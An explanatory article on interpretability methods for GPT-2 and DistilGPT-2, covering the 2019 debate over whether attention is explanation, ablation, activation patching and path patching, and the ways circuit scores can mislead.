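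The length of a contribution still doesn't show its direction. Two long vectors can cancel, as those from a completed pair of brackets do in the solutions to the Dyck task. GPT-2's head 10.7 may write a vector as long as a name mover head's but push the prediction the opposite way.

The other reason is that later layers can amplify, transform or ignore a head's output. In the year task, the heads' output favours "32", and only the feed-forward layers turn this into a preference for larger numbers. In the naming task, DistilGPT-2's induction heads had a small but statistically significant effect, which did not lead to correct answers because the model had no name movers after them.

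### The 2019 dispute over explanation

Researchers argued about what attention weights mean before they studied GPT-2's circuits. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace examined recurrent networks, an older type of model, that classified texts with an attention layer on top. The weights often agreed poorly with other measures of which words mattered. Jain and Wallace could also find very different weights that left a prediction almost unchanged, and concluded that the original weights did not explain the prediction.

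Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that a model learns its attention together with its other parameters, so changing the attention weights for one text at a time doesn't produce a model that could have arisen in training. They also argued that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what counts as an explanation. A plausible account of a prediction can be useful even if others are possible, unless it is meant to be the one true account.

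The dispute over whether attention explains predictions concerned models with a single attention layer close to the output. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and those in earlier layers feed into those in later ones, which makes it harder to infer from attention weights what caused a prediction. Researchers have since mostly stopped asking whether attention explains predictions in general, and instead test particular heads by changing them.

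### What ablation and patching add

Ablation means removing a component and measuring how much the model's behaviour changes. The simplest version sets a head's output to zero, but later layers may rely on the output's usual average, so the model can fail for reasons unrelated to the task. *Interpretability in the Wild* instead replaced each output with its average over similar sentences that contained three different names. Every prompt in the original task repeats one name, so replacing an output with its average over those prompts would not remove the information that a name was repeated.

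Activation patching moves information instead of removing it. The researcher runs the model on a normal prompt and on an altered one, then inserts a head's output from the normal run into the altered run. The share of the behaviour that comes back is

(patched result − altered result) / (normal result − altered result)

In DistilGPT-2, restoring head 0.1 in this way raised the probability of valid years by 0.283. The preprint divides this by a full difference of 0.547 to get a score of 0.52. Head 1.5 scores 0.47. The same heads score 0.61 and 0.56 in GPT-2, so they matter in both models. The preprint seems to use the same full difference for both models, although it could well differ between them. The two GPT-2 scores add up to more than 1, so they are not shares of a total. Restoring an early head also changes the input to later heads, so the same effect can be counted twice.

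Path patching separates these effects by changing only what one component sends to another along a chosen route. Hanna and colleagues used it on the feed-forward part of layer 8. Cutting that part's direct route to the output reduced performance on the year task by 14%, and cutting its routes through later feed-forward parts reduced performance by 39%. An attention plot does not show this difference, and ordinary patching would have given one combined figure.

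These methods can also mislead. *Interpretability in the Wild* reports that removing all three name movers at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads took over. That result alone would make the name movers seem unimportant, yet they do most of the naming in the intact model. The 26-head circuit on its own kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. But a targeted search found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, with a gap of up to 3.09 compared with the original logit difference of 3.56. So a circuit can reproduce a behaviour well and still leave out parts that the model uses.

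The scoring method can also make an explanation look better than it is. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* warns that differences can cancel. If leaving out the supposedly unimportant parts raises the loss by 1 on half the texts and lowers it by 1 on the other half, the average change is zero, although every prediction has changed. A percentage score can also look good because the baseline is so bad. Suppose a model's loss is 0.1 on normal text and 10.1 when every part of it receives the wrong text. An explanation that leaves the loss at 1.1 accounts for 90% of the difference, but the probability of the right token has fallen from 0.90 to 0.33.

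Patching works best when a model can do the task, so it is less informative about how DistilGPT-2 handles names. DistilGPT-2 ranks the wrong name higher even on a normal prompt, which leaves little correct behaviour for any head to restore. Patching the seven heads that correspond to early parts of GPT-2's circuit recovered almost nothing. These heads may have lost their function, or they may still detect repeated names but later layers don't use that information.

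The year task does not have this problem, but on that task the preprint reports patching results only for heads 0.1 and 1.5. The evidence for head 4.1 is its attention pattern and its direct contribution to the output. A stronger test would give this head alone a prompt with a different starting year and check whether the predicted years shift accordingly.
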